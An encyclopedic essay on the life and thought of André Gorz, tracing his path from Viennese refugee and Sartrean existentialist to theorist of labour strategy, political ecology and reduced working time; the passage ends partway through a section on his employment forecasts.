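# André Gorz: life and work, from Viennese refugee to theorist of a society beyond wage labour

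## How did a refugee from Vienna become a French existentialist writer?

André Gorz (1923–2007) was an Austrian-born French philosopher and journalist who wrote about work, ecology and individual freedom. He helped found the weekly *Le Nouvel Observateur* in 1964, and his books found readers among trade unionists, ecologists and the unemployed. His readers never agreed on what sort of thinker he was. In his last interview, quoted in Fourel and Gollain's *André Gorz* (2014), he said that the British saw him as an heir of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, and the Germans as a descendant of the Frankfurt School, the circle of Marxist social critics around Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse. The French saw him as a disciple of Ivan Illich, the critic of schools and modern medicine. Of these influences, Sartre's came first.

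### Vienna and Lausanne

Gorz was born Gerhart Hirsch in Vienna on 9 February 1923 (a few books give 1924). His parents, Robert and Maria, had both moved from Moravia after the Habsburg monarchy collapsed in 1918. Robert, a Jew, traded in timber. Maria, a Catholic fifteen years younger, was the daughter of a Czech opera singer and worked as Robert's secretary. Her father opposed the marriage because he thought Jewishness an incorrigible defect, according to *Introduction to a life* (2000), the opening chapter of Finn Bowring's book on Gorz. Neither parent had much sense of belonging to a nation or a religion. Robert converted to Catholicism in 1930, as antisemitism grew, and the family changed its name from Hirsch to Horst, which was less likely to provoke antisemites, as Corbin explains in a review of *André Gorz und die zweite Linke*.

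None of this protected the boy. When he was seven or eight, classmates pointed to a caricature of a Jew on a fence and told him that it was his father. In the spring of 1938, when Germany annexed Austria, he watched a man in the uniform of the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, make a Jewish mother and daughter wash his car while a crowd looked on approvingly. He described his own behaviour twenty years later in *The Traitor*. He may have pitied the women, but the man impressed him. *The 'Heron'* (2023), a study of his two autobiographical books, recounts that he stood with his arm raised among the people cheering the German troops, and that the next day he bought a large swastika badge for the lapel of his Tyrolean jacket.

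In 1939 Gorz's parents sent him, at sixteen, to a boarding school in Switzerland, out of reach of the German army. He spent the war there without them, and he would be stateless for at least fifteen years. He decided to make himself French. According to Gollain's *André, My Teacher* (2008), he compiled a dictionary of sentence fragments from every French author he read and learned to write by imitating them. In 1941 he enrolled in chemistry at Lausanne because other countries would recognise the qualification. He left with an engineering degree in 1945 but never made a living from it.

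Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the central work of French existentialism, was the book that mattered to Gorz in those years. Existentialists of Sartre's kind hold that people have no fixed nature and make themselves through their choices. Unlike a stone, a person can step back from being a waiter, an Austrian or a coward and ask whether to go on being one. Sartre calls this power "nothingness" because a person is never quite identical to any fact about himself. People who pretend not to have this power, and insist that they just are that way, live in what he calls bad faith.

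Existentialism would understandably have appealed to Gorz, a half-Jewish, half-Catholic Austrian without a passport who had tried several identities and found that none fit. It held that nobody has an essence, which meant that lacking one was nothing to be ashamed of.

Existentialism also gave him a way to think about alienation, the condition of people who cannot recognise themselves in their own actions, work or social role. Gorz said in 1984 that no other philosophical question helped him understand his own life so much. From early childhood, he said, "for other people, I was someone I could not be by myself". His mother had assigned him one role and his classmates another. Marxists mostly apply the word to workers, whose product and working day belong to somebody else, but Gorz began with the child's experience and turned to the worker's later.

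### The morality missing from Sartre

Gorz met Sartre in Switzerland in June 1946. Sartre and his companion, the philosopher Simone de Beauvoir, were impressed by how well he knew existentialism, according to The Independent's obituary, *Andre Gorz* (2007). Gorz was struck by how concrete and completely present Sartre was. Finn Bowring, in *The writer's malady*, reports that Gorz could find nothing of this in *Being and Nothingness*, where Sartre had concluded that all choices are equally absurd, so that getting drunk alone comes to the same thing as leading nations. If that is right, freedom gives nobody a reason to do one thing rather than another, and no morality follows, which was a serious gap for someone who had once bought the badge.

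That same year Gorz set out to fill that gap. He spent ten years on the manuscript, *Fondements pour une morale* ("Foundations for a Morality"), which ran to 1,500 pages. He built it on Sartre's account of time, in which consciousness has a past that it cannot alter, a present from which it looks at things, and a future towards which it projects itself. Gorz asks what sort of life results when a person gives priority to one of the three.

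Someone who values the past accepts what is already there, his body and the local customs, and lets it fill his life. Gorz calls the resulting values vital; examples would be health and the comfort of familiar things.

Someone who values the present refuses to let the given facts define him and treats his own consciousness as the origin of all experience. This attitude produces aesthetic values. *André Gorz, de l'existentialisme au salut par les TIC* (Flipo, 2017) lists the characters Gorz places in this group: the detached spectator, the adventurer and the gambler with their splendidly useless pursuits, the rebel, the saint, and the poet, who is a defeated rebel.

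Someone who values the future returns to the given facts, this time to change them, and moral values appear only at this point.

Gorz ranks each level above the last because it demands more distance from the facts, and so more effort. He argues for moving up because each way of living runs into contradictions that it cannot settle on its own terms. The aesthetes, for instance, keep their freedom pure but have no effect on anything; Dick Howard, in *André Gorz & the Philosophical Foundation of the Political*, reads the long chapter on them as a record of self-defeat. A person can see these contradictions, and put the lower values in their place, only from the next level up. People who stay where they are harden into types, and Gorz spends much of the book cataloguing them. His examples of alienated life include the Epicurean cultivating his garden, the Stoic who is free only inwardly and the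 resigned believer, all of whom treat unhappiness as a fact of nature. People who reach the top do not have to give up the lower values, and Gorz's ideal, in Gollain's summary, is a person who finds fulfilment on all three levels.

The last step is what Sartre, Beauvoir and their ally Francis Jeanson called a moral conversion. A person stops trying to *be* something, such as a good son or a proper Frenchman, and chooses to be a project, someone always working toward his own ends. Gorz held that these ends must also hold up in the world, so wanting them is not enough.

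Sartre had put the solitary drunk and the leader of nations on the same level. Gorz's scheme ranks the leader higher, provided that he is trying to change what he finds and is not just enjoying his own strength, the vice Gorz saw in Nietzsche. But the scheme ranks ways of choosing, and two people who both take up the facts in order to change them may want opposite changes. Gorz knew which change he wanted and already wrote of Marxism as the total reconquest of man by himself, though it is hard to see how the three levels alone would lead anyone to that goal.

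Publishers rejected the manuscript, and Galilée published a shortened version only in 1977, chiefly for Sartre specialists. Most scholars date the writing to 1946–55. Machado, reviewing Willy Gianinazzi's archival biography *André Gorz*, dates the writing to 1945–55 and the publication to 1975, but the publication date looks like a slip.

### Paris and the new names

Gorz wrote most of these pages in Paris. He had met Doreen Keir, a young woman newly arrived from England, at a poker game in Lausanne in September 1947. She became known as Dorine in France. They moved to Paris in June 1949 and married three months later. At first he supported himself with secretarial work, for a pacifist organisation called the World Citizens' Movement and then for the military attaché at the Indian embassy.

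In 1951 he joined *Paris-Presse*, a right-wing tabloid, where he wrote a daily digest of the foreign newspapers, nearly always with Dorine's help. He learned that French readers would not accept a German name so soon after the war. He now used the French first name Gérard, but the paper already had two Gérards, so he took the pen name Michel Bosquet. In 1955 a former colleague, Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, hired him to cover international economic news at the weekly *L'Express*. Both dates follow Gianinazzi, as Machado reports him.

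Sources disagree about when Gorz became French. Gollain says 1954, while Bowring and Corbin connect it with his job at *L'Express* in 1955. Another date given is 12 April 1957, with the former prime minister Pierre Mendès-France backing the application. If the latest date is right, Gorz began his first published book while he was still stateless.

He needed another pseudonym for that book because its politics might endanger his standing as a French citizen and its contents would hurt his mother if she read it. He found "Gorz" stamped by the manufacturer on a pair of Austrian army binoculars inherited from his father. Görz is also the German name of a town on the border of Italy and Slovenia, whose history, Bowring observes, is as ambiguous as Gorz's own. Gorz knew that his reasons for using all these pseudonyms were not only professional, and Gollain notes that each false identity was another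 way to reject his own.

### *The Traitor*

When Gorz handed the finished *Fondements* to Sartre in 1956, he had to admit that ten years of describing moral conversion had not converted him. Losing himself in abstract thought had been another way of hiding. He suspected that Sartre would never read the manuscript, and immediately began another book, in which he would apply the method to himself.

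*The Traitor* (1958) opens with Gorz watching from a window as Sartre, under the name of Morel, steps out of a dark doorway with an editor. Gorz already knows that nobody will publish his manuscript, "the thing". He lists his asceticism, fixed routines and mania for system as if describing a specimen, and calls these habits a "constant total means of existing as little as possible". Then he looks for their origin in childhood. He could not be the son his mother wanted. He lisped and stammered, and after treatment cured him he spoke so quietly that he was nicknamed Mumbler. At four or five he hid under couches and behind curtains, pretending to be a tiny animal that no one wanted. Gorz calls this his choice of nullity, since by being nobody he could not disappoint anyone. Discovering that he was half Jewish, being taunted and spending years in exile in Switzerland later gave him new reasons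 to renew that choice.

Gorz uses Freud to explain the family and Marx to explain the society around it, and finds that both account for his condition but not for what he made of it. He calls what he made of it a "choice", meaning the child's answer to a situation he had not picked. The word may not suit anything a four-year-old does under a couch, but it matters because a grown man can revise an answer, whereas he cannot change a cause that lies thirty years back.

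Part of the revision is grammatical. Gorz calls himself "he" through the sections titled "We", "They" and "You", and switches to the first person in the last, "I". Marcus notes in *An Invitation to Life* that the progression is less tidy than the titles suggest, because "I" appears at the very beginning and the final section returns to "he" within a few lines.

Gorz recognises that writing is part of his condition, since re-creating the world in words let him treat the real one as inessential. He reasons that a man whom no nation or class will claim can side with those for whom society has no use, so he makes not belonging a basis for action rather than trying to cure it by acquiring an identity. In the terms of the *Fondements*, this is the third level, where a person takes up the facts in order to change them. He also accepts that others will draw him in further than he intended, which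 he considers unavoidable if an action is to be real.

Sartre wrote a long preface, "Of Rats and Men", in which he calls the book "the conversion itself" rather than the story of a convert. He says it proves to readers that they can and must invent themselves, though it leaves them to do it themselves. The book was a success and established both the author's reputation and the name André Gorz.

Nearly fifty years later, Gorz partly retracted this account in *Letter to D* (2006), addressed to Dorine the year before they died together. He denied that writing *The Traitor* had converted him. He now thought the change came after publication, when the book existed in public and he had to answer for what it contained. This contradicts the main point of Sartre's preface but fits the *Fondements* rather well, since that work gives an intention little weight until it has been tried in the world.

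The other correction concerned Dorine. In *The Traitor* she appears as "Kay", a lost and lonely foreigner whose life he had made liveable. In fact she had plenty of friends and a fiancé waiting in England. Bowring recalls that the passages began to trouble her as she grew older, and that she asked how long readers would go on seeing her like that. Howard stresses the guilt Gorz felt when he reread the book for a new edition in 2005. Gorz explained that happy love had seemed to him at the time "too banal, too private, too common" for a writer concerned with the universal. He had presented his bond with her as a vow made on principle, when she had made him want to exist.

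The self-invention that Sartre admired in Gorz was less solitary than either man had suggested, and it may never have been complete. Bowring, who knew Gorz at eighty, found him still essentially the person described in *The Traitor*, barely audible and devoted to routine. Gorz said on French radio in 2005 that he had defended the subject with some passion in his philosophical books. On whether he had accepted himself as a subject, he said, "In the abstract, yes, but in practice little."

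## How did he move from labour strategy to political ecology?

In 1959 Gorz expected industrial workers to take over the factories, but twenty years later he doubted that a free society could use much of the machinery inside them. His view changed gradually, and he worked out much of the change in magazine articles.

*La morale de l'histoire* (1959, "The Morality of History") joins his existentialism to his politics. Gorz had just read through Marx and was unhappy with the Marxists. As Flipo explains, they treated a person's thoughts as a mere reflection of his economic position, so they could not say why any particular worker would want a revolution. Gorz took his account of the individual from Sartre but kept Marx's conclusion. Workers have nothing to defend except their own lives, so whatever they demand for themselves they can demand for everybody. He also rejected the view that prosperity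 had bought them off. He argued that a richer society produces richer needs, and that a need is not false just because people elsewhere do not feel it.

### Two magazines

Under the pen name Michel Bosquet, Gorz explained the economy to readers of *L'Express* until 1964, when the weekly abandoned its centre-left line. He left with Jean Daniel, Serge Lafaurie, Jacques-Laurent Bost and K.S. Karol to found *Le Nouvel Observateur*, which Daniel and Claude Perdriel created by relaunching *France-Observateur*, a magazine dating from 1950. By 1981 the new weekly had a circulation of 385,000, more people than most works of theory reach.

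Gorz did his theoretical work at *Les Temps modernes*, the journal Sartre had founded with Beauvoir and the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He joined its editorial committee in 1961 and took charge of the editing in 1969. Howard describes him as the leading political thinker on its board for many years. He used the position to introduce French readers to the Italian left, above all to Bruno Trentin, a communist who led the metalworkers, and Vittorio Foa, a left-wing socialist. Both belonged to the CGIL, a large union federation. People's relationship to their work was one of this current's main themes, according to La Vie des idées' *André Gorz, Thinker of Emancipation*, and became the theme of Gorz's next book.

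### *Strategy for Labor*

When Gorz wrote *Strategy for Labor* (1964), people on the right and the left were assuring him that workers had settled into capitalist society and only wanted to consume more, as he recalled in the preface to the Spanish edition, *Estrategia Obrera y Neocapitalismo* (1969). He accepted part of this. Destitute people did not need a picture of socialism to revolt, he argued, since nothing could be worse than what they had. But by the 1960s only about a fifth of the French and American populations were still destitute. They were small farmers in outlying regions, old people, the unemployed and the unskilled, who shared needs but had no common idea of how to meet them. Gorz therefore concluded that socialists would have to find another reason for socialism.

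Gorz found a grievance in work itself. A wage rise gives workers more money but no say in what the firm makes or how it makes it, and they spend the extra money on goods that other firms have chosen because they sell. This was the workers' version of the alienation that Gorz had known as a child. In Marx's account, what people do together turns into a hostile power over them, in the form of capital and the market. Gorz regarded much of consumption as compensation for workers' lack of control. Poverty remained too, but it was relative, since advertisers presented as normal a way of life that most people could not afford.

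He also thought that employers were training the people who could replace them. Automated plants need workers with more schooling, who oversee more of the production process and start to wonder what it is for. Even manual workers constantly solve problems that the planners never noticed, and Gorz believed that the younger ones saw how absurd it was to deny them any autonomy. If workers already correct the plan, it is hard to defend the hierarchy above them as technically necessary. This shows that skilled workers might be able to run production, but not that they want to. Gorz admitted that they would not automatically become aware of the contradiction between their abilities and their lack of autonomy, and in *Farewell to the Working Class* (1980) he stopped expecting them to.

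Gorz thought the Communists had wasted thirty years waiting for capitalism to collapse. Some labour leaders even feared large victories, in case comfortable workers lost interest in revolution. Gorz proposed that unions instead pursue "non-reformist reforms". Reformists drop any demand the existing system cannot accommodate, however deeply people need it. Gorz wanted unions to start from human needs and then work out what would have to change to meet them. *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021) quotes him, in translation, describing this as thinking "not in terms of what can be, but what should be".

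His example was a demand for 500,000 new homes a year. The reform would be neo-capitalist if the government subsidised private builders and guaranteed their profits out of taxes. It would be anti-capitalist if the government expropriated the landowners and made construction a public service, because this would eliminate an important source of private profit.

Gorz also required that the people who demand a structural reform carry it out or control it themselves, so no nationalisation qualified on its own. Nationalising steel, a favourite proposal of the left, might even strengthen capitalism. Steel was a declining industry with low profits, and its owners would gladly take the state's money and invest it more profitably elsewhere.

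He made the same distinction within the firm. An employer may let a union help carry out a plan and discuss its effects, but give it no say in the criteria behind the plan. Gorz calls this subordinate power, because the union shares the blame for decisions it didn't make. Workers have autonomous power when they can see the figures beforehand and reject the plan's premises. Italian metalworkers had won something similar after nine months of struggle, but he warned that they could use it only if they stayed mobilised. He saw such power as a first step towards self-management, in which workers control production instead of owners or the state. Activists in the CFDT, a French union federation, were among his most receptive readers.

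Gorz conceded that employers and governments could absorb any such gain, but held that workers had to run the risk because armed insurrection was out of the question and a movement that only waited would fall apart. Revolutionaries were unconvinced. Ian Birchall, in his review *Socialism and Revolution* (1975), placed Gorz among the "centrists" who hedge on whether workers must smash the existing state. The charge had some basis, since Gorz left open whether a revolutionary seizure of power might still be necessary later. The Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, WSWS (2007), scorned his "new working class" of technicians and the "self-proclaimed revolutionary reforms" they were supposed to win.

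Engler and Engler are sympathetic to Gorz but find it hard to extract precise standards from his work. They also report critics who think the content of a demand hardly matters because only the struggle transforms anything. The housing example is a decent reply to those critics, because two equally militant campaigns could leave different people owning the land. But it also supports the complaint about standards, since marchers can't tell from the slogan "500,000 homes" which kind of reform they are marching for.

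### May 1968 and the university

Gorz put the case to British readers in the 1968 volume of the *Socialist Register*, a left-wing annual. He wrote that European workers would not rise up for slightly better pay or some extra public housing, and he foresaw no crisis that would drive them to a revolutionary general strike. A few months later, France was on strike. In *André Gorz*, a 2007 post on the blog Crooked Timber, Chris Bertram remembers the ridicule that followed and concludes that Gorz was right after all. That is a little generous, because although Gorz was right that no revolution was coming, he had not expected a strike on anything like that scale.

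Gorz took the events of May 1968 as confirmation of his views. In the 1969 preface, he wrote that the students and strikers wanted a say over their own activity and refused the consolations consumer society offered instead. They lacked the organisations to achieve anything lasting. Many car workers doubted the demand for a minimum wage of 1,000 francs a month because they expected employers to take the money back through higher prices and faster work. Without a programme to prevent this, workers who won higher pay could lose what they had gained.

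After 1968 Gorz shifted his attention from who owns the factory to the division of labour, particularly the split between those who plan the work and those who carry it out. He also became more critical of unions. In 1964 he had considered them the best place for workers to develop class consciousness, but by November 1970 he was attacking trade unionism before an audience in the United States, as Landau (1970) reported in *French Socialist Blasts Unionism*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper. He argued that working-class movements would fail unless people learned during the struggle to make production serve their own needs.

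He had applied the same critique to education that April, in *Destroy the University* (1970). French universities promised that anyone with ability could study and rise in society. He argued that this promise was credible only while few people took it up. Once a majority of young people seek degrees, either the state restricts entry and exposes the promise as false, or it lets everyone in and the degrees lose their value on the job market. Students who still want to learn must then ask what their studies are for. Gorz thought the university could not give them a reason, because it taught knowledge cut off from both productive work and political action. He therefore wanted students to make the university unworkable, though he granted that they could not abolish the division of labour without the workers.

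Two members of the editorial committee of *Les Temps modernes*, the psychoanalyst Jean-Bertrand Pontalis and the writer Bernard Pingaud, resigned over the article. Gorz also fell out with the opposite side, criticising the Maoists, whom Sartre supported and who had gained influence at the journal from 1971. In 1974 he gave up the editorship after a disagreement about an article on Lotta Continua, an Italian far-left group.

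### Marcuse, Illich and degrowth

Gorz was one of the first people in France to read Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). Marcuse held that comfort binds people to the system that supplies it, and that American workers no longer opposed capitalism. Gorz objected that Marcuse was generalising from the United States, and that French and Italian workers had a stronger sense of class. The two met by chance at a Mexican university school in 1966 and became friends. They drew closer after May 1968, according to Duverger's *Les enfants de Marcuse* (2022). Both now thought that students, feminists and the civil rights movement would start a revolution, with the working class as its necessary support.

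Illich gave Gorz a vocabulary for criticising technology. Gorz met Illich in 1971, translated his work for both of his own magazines, and strengthened the connection after a trip to California in 1974. Illich thought that tools and institutions that grow past a certain size leave people less able to look after themselves. He called a tool convivial if people can use it for their own purposes without depending on experts. He spoke of a radical monopoly when an industrial product crowds out the alternatives so thoroughly that nobody can manage without it. Gorz adopted both terms but put more of the blame on capitalism than Illich did.

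*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report by Donella Meadows and colleagues, made the exhaustion of the planet front-page news. On 13 June 1972, at Gorz's initiative, *Le Nouvel Observateur* held a public debate in Paris on ecology and revolution. The speakers included Marcuse, the sociologist Edgar Morin, the CFDT's leader Edmond Maire and Sicco Mansholt, the president of the European Commission, who had come out in favour of "negative growth". Gorz, appearing as Bosquet, raised the idea of *décroissance*, or degrowth, and asked whether capitalism could survive it. He was wary of the Meadows report, which had received help from Ford, Fiat and Volkswagen, and warned that business would use ecology for its own purposes.

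Gorz's reasoning was partly economic. Clean air, fresh water and fertile soil are free until industry uses them up and people have to start producing them. Investment and prices then keep rising while nobody is better off. He concluded that people could live better by making and consuming less, and so rejected productivism, the belief, common to capitalists and many socialists, that more production is always better.

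### The car

Gorz's model case was the car. In *The Social Ideology of the Motorcar* (1973), written for the ecologist monthly *Le Sauvage*, he compares cars to seaside villas, luxuries that a very rich minority once had to itself. A bicycle or a vacuum cleaner is just as useful when all the neighbours own one, but if every family had a seaside villa, each would get a strip of coast too narrow to enjoy. Sharing the sea would require public beaches instead.

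The first motorists had a privilege of the same kind, because they could travel faster than everybody else. Once everybody drives, they all sit in the same traffic and the car loses most of its advantage, but by then people cannot do without it. Public transport has declined, and because cars made longer journeys practical, planners have put homes, shops and jobs too far apart to reach without a car. Gorz supports this argument with Illich's calculation that a typical American devotes more than 1,500 hours a year to his car, including the hours he works to pay for it, and covers about 10,000 kilometres. That comes to between six and seven kilometres an hour, about the speed of a brisk walk.

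Gorz argues that any politician who promised every citizen a comfortable parking space and an open road at 150 kilometres an hour would be a demagogue, and he complains that even the left does not object but treats the car as a sacred cow. He thinks driving is partly responsible, since it encourages each driver to believe he can get ahead at the expense of the rest. Joaquín Valdivielso's obituary in *Ecología Política* (2007) quotes Gorz's conclusion that only a cultural revolution would break the circle, and that no ruling class of the right or the "left" would start one.

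The argument is strongest in cities, since a driver on an empty rural road loses nothing when someone far away buys a car. The walking-pace average includes hours at work, so it does not mean that any particular trip would be quicker on foot. But the pattern extends beyond cars. In 1970 Gorz had already argued that university degrees lose their advantage when everybody has one.

### Two ecologies and the nuclear campaign

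In "Their Ecology and Ours" (1974), which opens the English collection *Ecology as Politics* under the title "Two Kinds of Ecology", Gorz argued that capitalists would eventually supply a cleaner environment if that were all ecologists wanted. Firms would resist environmental limits for as long as they could, then accept them, find new business in cleaning up and pass the cost on to the public. He therefore saw ecological struggle as a stage rather than an end in itself, and Valdivielso reports that he compared it to the campaigns for universal suffrage and for Sundays off. For Gorz, political ecology meant defending people's control over their lives and needs against both the market and rule by experts.

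Gorz feared experts at least as much as the market. A state could respect every ecological limit by letting specialists ration what people consume, a prospect he called technofascism. He saw this danger most clearly in nuclear power. Much of the Marxist left supported the French nuclear programme, assuming a socialist government could run the same reactors for the common good. Gorz replied that some technologies require central control whoever is in office, and that without different tools a change of society would remain "formal and illusory".

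Gorz spent about ten years in the anti-nuclear movement, which damaged his position at *Le Nouvel Observateur*. Électricité de France, the state electricity company, withdrew its advertising from the weekly. When his editors refused to let him publish a special issue on nuclear power, he took it to the consumer magazine *Que Choisir?*. The editors sidelined him in favour of more conventional economists.

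### Did Illich change his mind?

Scholars disagree about how much of this was new. In *De Marx a Illich* (2016), Machado treats the 1970s as a transition and argues that Gorz was until then an orthodox Marxist who wanted a statist socialism and viewed work and industrial technology favourably. Céline Marty takes the opposite view in *L'écologie libertaire d'André Gorz* (2025). According to Vaillant's review, *L'autogestion, partout, tout le temps* (2025), she maintains that Marcuse and Illich enriched a position Gorz already held. He had learned from *operaismo*, a current of Italian Marxism that began in the factories of the 1960s, that employers design machines to control workers, so workers cannot simply take them over unchanged. On her reading, Gorz sought self-management throughout, first of production, then of needs and finally of time.

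Marty is right about Gorz's politics. In 1964 Gorz already wanted needs to determine both what people made and how they made it, and he distrusted the central state. He had also been reading American critics of affluence such as the journalist Vance Packard and the economist J.K. Galbraith, and *The writer's malady* traces most of the ingredients of his ecology to that reading. But Machado has the better case on technology. In *Le socialisme difficile* (1967) Gorz wrote that industrial techniques were as dehumanising as they had been a century earlier, but he expected to abolish them by developing the productive forces further. He also believed that socialism could win only by becoming rich. Ten years later he no longer expected more industry to repair the harm industry had done, most likely because of Illich.

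### Ecology for whose sake?

The resulting ecology is openly centred on human beings. Gorz preferred self-regulating natural systems to ones run by experts because they leave people freer, and he warned against a quasi-religious cult of nature. Vaillant wonders whether this leaves enough room for other sentient creatures. He also questions Gorz's confidence that people freed from capitalism would limit their needs to what ecosystems can bear, particularly as Gorz developed his position before global warming was well known.

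Gollain (2017), in *André Gorz, une écologie à même le corps*, defends Gorz. She points out that he did not see people as minds separate from nature. They have an "inner nature", a body that feels cold and finds noise above 80 decibels painful, and it gives them reasons to rebel against the surroundings industry makes for them. She adds that he refused to treat survival as an end in itself, regardless of the world people would have to survive in, and that only human beings can set themselves goals, including rescuing the biosphere from their own actions. This last argument establishes that humans have to do the rescuing, but a critic could accept it and still hold that a river or a heron is worth saving for its own sake. Gorz offered no argument against that view and little support for it.

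## Why did he give up on the working class and argue for less work?

In *Farewell to the Working Class* (1980) Gorz went beyond his doubts about factory machinery and argued that workers could not take over the productive system at all. The book's title offended many on the left, and the title of its first chapter, "The Working Class According to Saint Marx", probably added to the offence.

### Marx's two premises

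Gorz reduces Marx's case for socialism to two claims, which Flipo quotes. The first is that industrial growth creates the material basis of socialism, meaning enough productive power to free everyone from want. The second is that it also creates a working class able to take over that power and manage all of it collectively. If both are true, capitalists bring about their own replacement by expanding industry. Gorz held a very similar view in 1964.

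In 1980 he still accepted the first claim, and thought industry could already produce practically enough for everyone, but he now denied the second. Skilled workers had once run production. ZNetwork's *André Gorz Was the Theorist Who Predicted the Revolt* explains that the boss and the chief engineer depended on these workers' know-how, while the workers could do the job without either of them. Taylorism, the practice of splitting jobs into small, timed tasks, and later automation reduced such workers' numbers and influence. Someone who carries out one step of a process, in a plant that makes one part for other plants, has no control that he could extend to the whole process. Thousands of such workers together still lack that control, because managers and machines connect their tasks. Gorz therefore gave up the idea that workers could self-manage the entire process of production.

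Gorz argued that letting workers appoint their own coordinators would change little, even if no manager understands the whole system either. In a system of this size, he thought, power belongs to the positions, and whoever fills them has to do what the system requires.

He also thought Marx had derived the second claim from a philosophy of history that combined Christianity, Hegel and faith in science, rather than from observing workers. That philosophy gave the proletariat a mission whether or not actual proletarians wanted one. This criticism was less original than it sounded. The sociologist Robert Castel (2013), in *Salariat ou revenu d’existence ?*, points out that Michel Crozier, who was not on the left, had declared the "religious phase" of the proletariat over in 1959.

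### The non-class of non-workers

Gorz placed his hopes instead in a "non-class of non-workers": the unemployed, temporary and part-time staff, and people with more education than their jobs required, who all regarded the hours at work as dead time. They did not form a class, because they had no common place in production and did not want to be known by their jobs. Their aim, according to a passage in For Work / Against Work's *Gorz Citations*, was "winning the power no longer to function as a worker". According to Gorz, they were already the majority. Granter and Aroles (2023), in *Crisis and Utopia*, see this group as a forerunner of what sociologists now call the precariat, and Gorz as an early observer of the gig economy.

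Many Marxists regarded this as desertion. WSWS objected that Gorz blamed technology for oppression that comes from private ownership and production for profit, and that on his view workers' control would change nothing. Marty, in the 2025 study reviewed by Vaillant, argues that Gorz never abandoned revolution. She reads him as seeking a larger collective subject that would unite the most radical workers with peasants, ecologists, students, feminists and anti-racists, and later with the unemployed and people in insecure jobs.

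Gorz's dealings with trade unions support her view that he had not written workers off. In a paper submitted to a conference of Christian unions in Brussels in December 1986, he wrote that unions were the best-organised part of any wider movement and that its success would largely depend on them. He wanted them to open neighbourhood centres with courses, film clubs and repair shops, where people could drop in until late at night.

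Barrow's more damaging complaint is that none of the post-Marxists, including Gorz, identified who would bring about the change. Gorz's non-workers share a grievance, but a temp who walks out can't stop production as the Italian metalworkers could. Gorz admitted that these non-workers had no overall idea of the society they wanted, though he considered this a strength as well as a weakness.

### Work that nobody can abolish

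*Farewell* opens by contrasting a market gardener, who is working, with a miner who grows leeks behind his house by choice. The market gardener does heteronomous work, whose aims and organisation come from outside the person who does it. The miner's gardening is autonomous activity, which people choose freely and do for its own sake. Gorz took both terms from Illich and used them to rework Marx's distinction, in the third volume of *Capital*, between the realm of necessity and the realm of freedom.

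Gorz did not think a modern society could abolish heteronomous work. It has to produce necessities and keep itself running as a material system, with railways, telephone networks, hospitals and courts. All of these require strangers to perform standard tasks that fit together. He allowed one exception, small communities of the monastic kind, where religion gives every task its meaning. Fourel and Gollain add that he associated the dream of running a whole society like a family with totalitarianism, because it leaves individuals no part of themselves outside their social role.

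Gorz reasoned that if such work will always be with us, people should do it as efficiently as possible and then go home. Castel quotes his estimate that it might take only two hours a day, or about ten years of a life. In the 1960s Gorz had wanted workers to win power on the job. Now he would accept dull work if it took little time, though he still urged unions to fight for better jobs.

The two kinds of activity are not always as easy to tell apart as in the example of the leeks. Gorz conceded in 1988 that cooking a meal or bringing up a child can be a chore or a pleasure, depending on how much time a person has, and by 1997 he had stopped dividing life into two spheres.

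### Microchips and Saint Monday

Though a veteran of the anti-nuclear movement, Gorz welcomed the microchip in *Paths to Paradise* (1983) because he thought microelectronics, unlike the giant technologies of the industrial age, neither imposed nor ruled out any particular kind of development. It also let firms produce more with less labour and capital. Under capitalism this creates a problem, because people who earn no wages cannot buy the goods. Gorz foresaw a minority in secure jobs, surrounded by people competing to sell them domestic or sexual services. He thought governments might also pay people to consume, to keep them quiet.

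He was more hopeful about the alternative, partly because he did not think of work as a permanent human need. *Critique of Economic Reason* (1988; English translation 1989) describes work as a modern invention. People have always made an effort, but Gorz uses "work" to mean an activity done for someone else, for pay, at times and for purposes the payer decides. He claims such work has dominated whole societies for only about two hundred years, and that some of the first factory owners went bankrupt because they could not get people to work full days all week.

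Even in the early twentieth century, many craftsmen took "Saint Monday" off, or worked day and night for a while and then stopped. Gorz, drawing on the historian Christian Topalov, says that the best workers were often among them. Officials deliberately ended the practice. William Beveridge, later an architect of the British welfare state, explained in evidence published in 1910 that labour exchanges would give the casual worker's odd day to a man who already had four days' work. The casual worker would then have to be "trained and disciplined into better ways". Gorz thought that if governments and employers had to create the full-time norm, people could also undo it.

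Economists usually replied that people who lose jobs to machines find new ones in services. Gorz answered by comparing the hours that machines and services save with the hours they require. A washing machine saves its owner more hours than she works to pay for it. A cleaner who spends an hour saving her client an hour saves no time overall, and the client gains only if he earns more in that hour than he pays her. Such jobs therefore depend on inequality, and Gorz regarded them as the return of a servant class, which had made up 14 per cent of the British working population between 1851 and 1911. The argument works well for cleaning and pizza delivery, but less well for surgeons or piano teachers, whose clients cannot do the work themselves.

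### Twenty thousand hours

Gorz instead proposed that everybody should work less without losing pay. He put a working life in the 1980s at 40,000 to 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 to 31 years at the usual 1,600 hours a year. He wanted to reduce it to between 20,000 and 30,000 hours.

At the lower figure, someone who spread the work over 40 years would average 500 hours a year, or ten hours a week for fifty weeks. Someone else might work 1,000 hours a year for twenty years, or finish in twelve and a half years at the old pace. People could stop for two years to build a house or look after a dying relative. They would still receive their full monthly income, sometimes in advance and sometimes in arrears, much as workers are already paid during holidays.

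Employers could not bear the cost alone. In highly automated firms wages made up only 5 to 10 per cent of costs, but on farms, on building sites and in schools, doubling hourly pay would have been ruinous. Gorz therefore borrowed the idea of a "second cheque" from the writer Guy Aznar. Firms would pay for the hours people worked, and a public fund would pay the same rate for the hours they no longer had to work. Someone who went from 1,600 hours a year to 1,000 would get 62.5 per cent of her income from the firm and 37.5 per cent from the fund. If the average fell to 500 hours, the fund's share would be 69 per cent.

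Gorz rejected financing it with a tax on robots, which would punish firms for investing. He preferred a sales tax like VAT, with higher rates on goods that had become cheap to make and on those society considered less useful. Exports would be exempt. A fund that pays more than two-thirds of the nation's wages would need an enormous tax, and the government would in effect set many prices. Gorz openly accepted this and called them "political prices".

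### Did employment shrink?

Gorz based the plan on a forecast in the Brussels paper, which he reprinted in the 1988 book. He estimated that productivity was rising by 3 to 4 per cent a year and production by about 2 per cent, so the economy needed about 2 per cent less labour each year. Even at that pace, he wrote, the need for labour would fall by 22 per cent in ten years and by about a third in fifteen.

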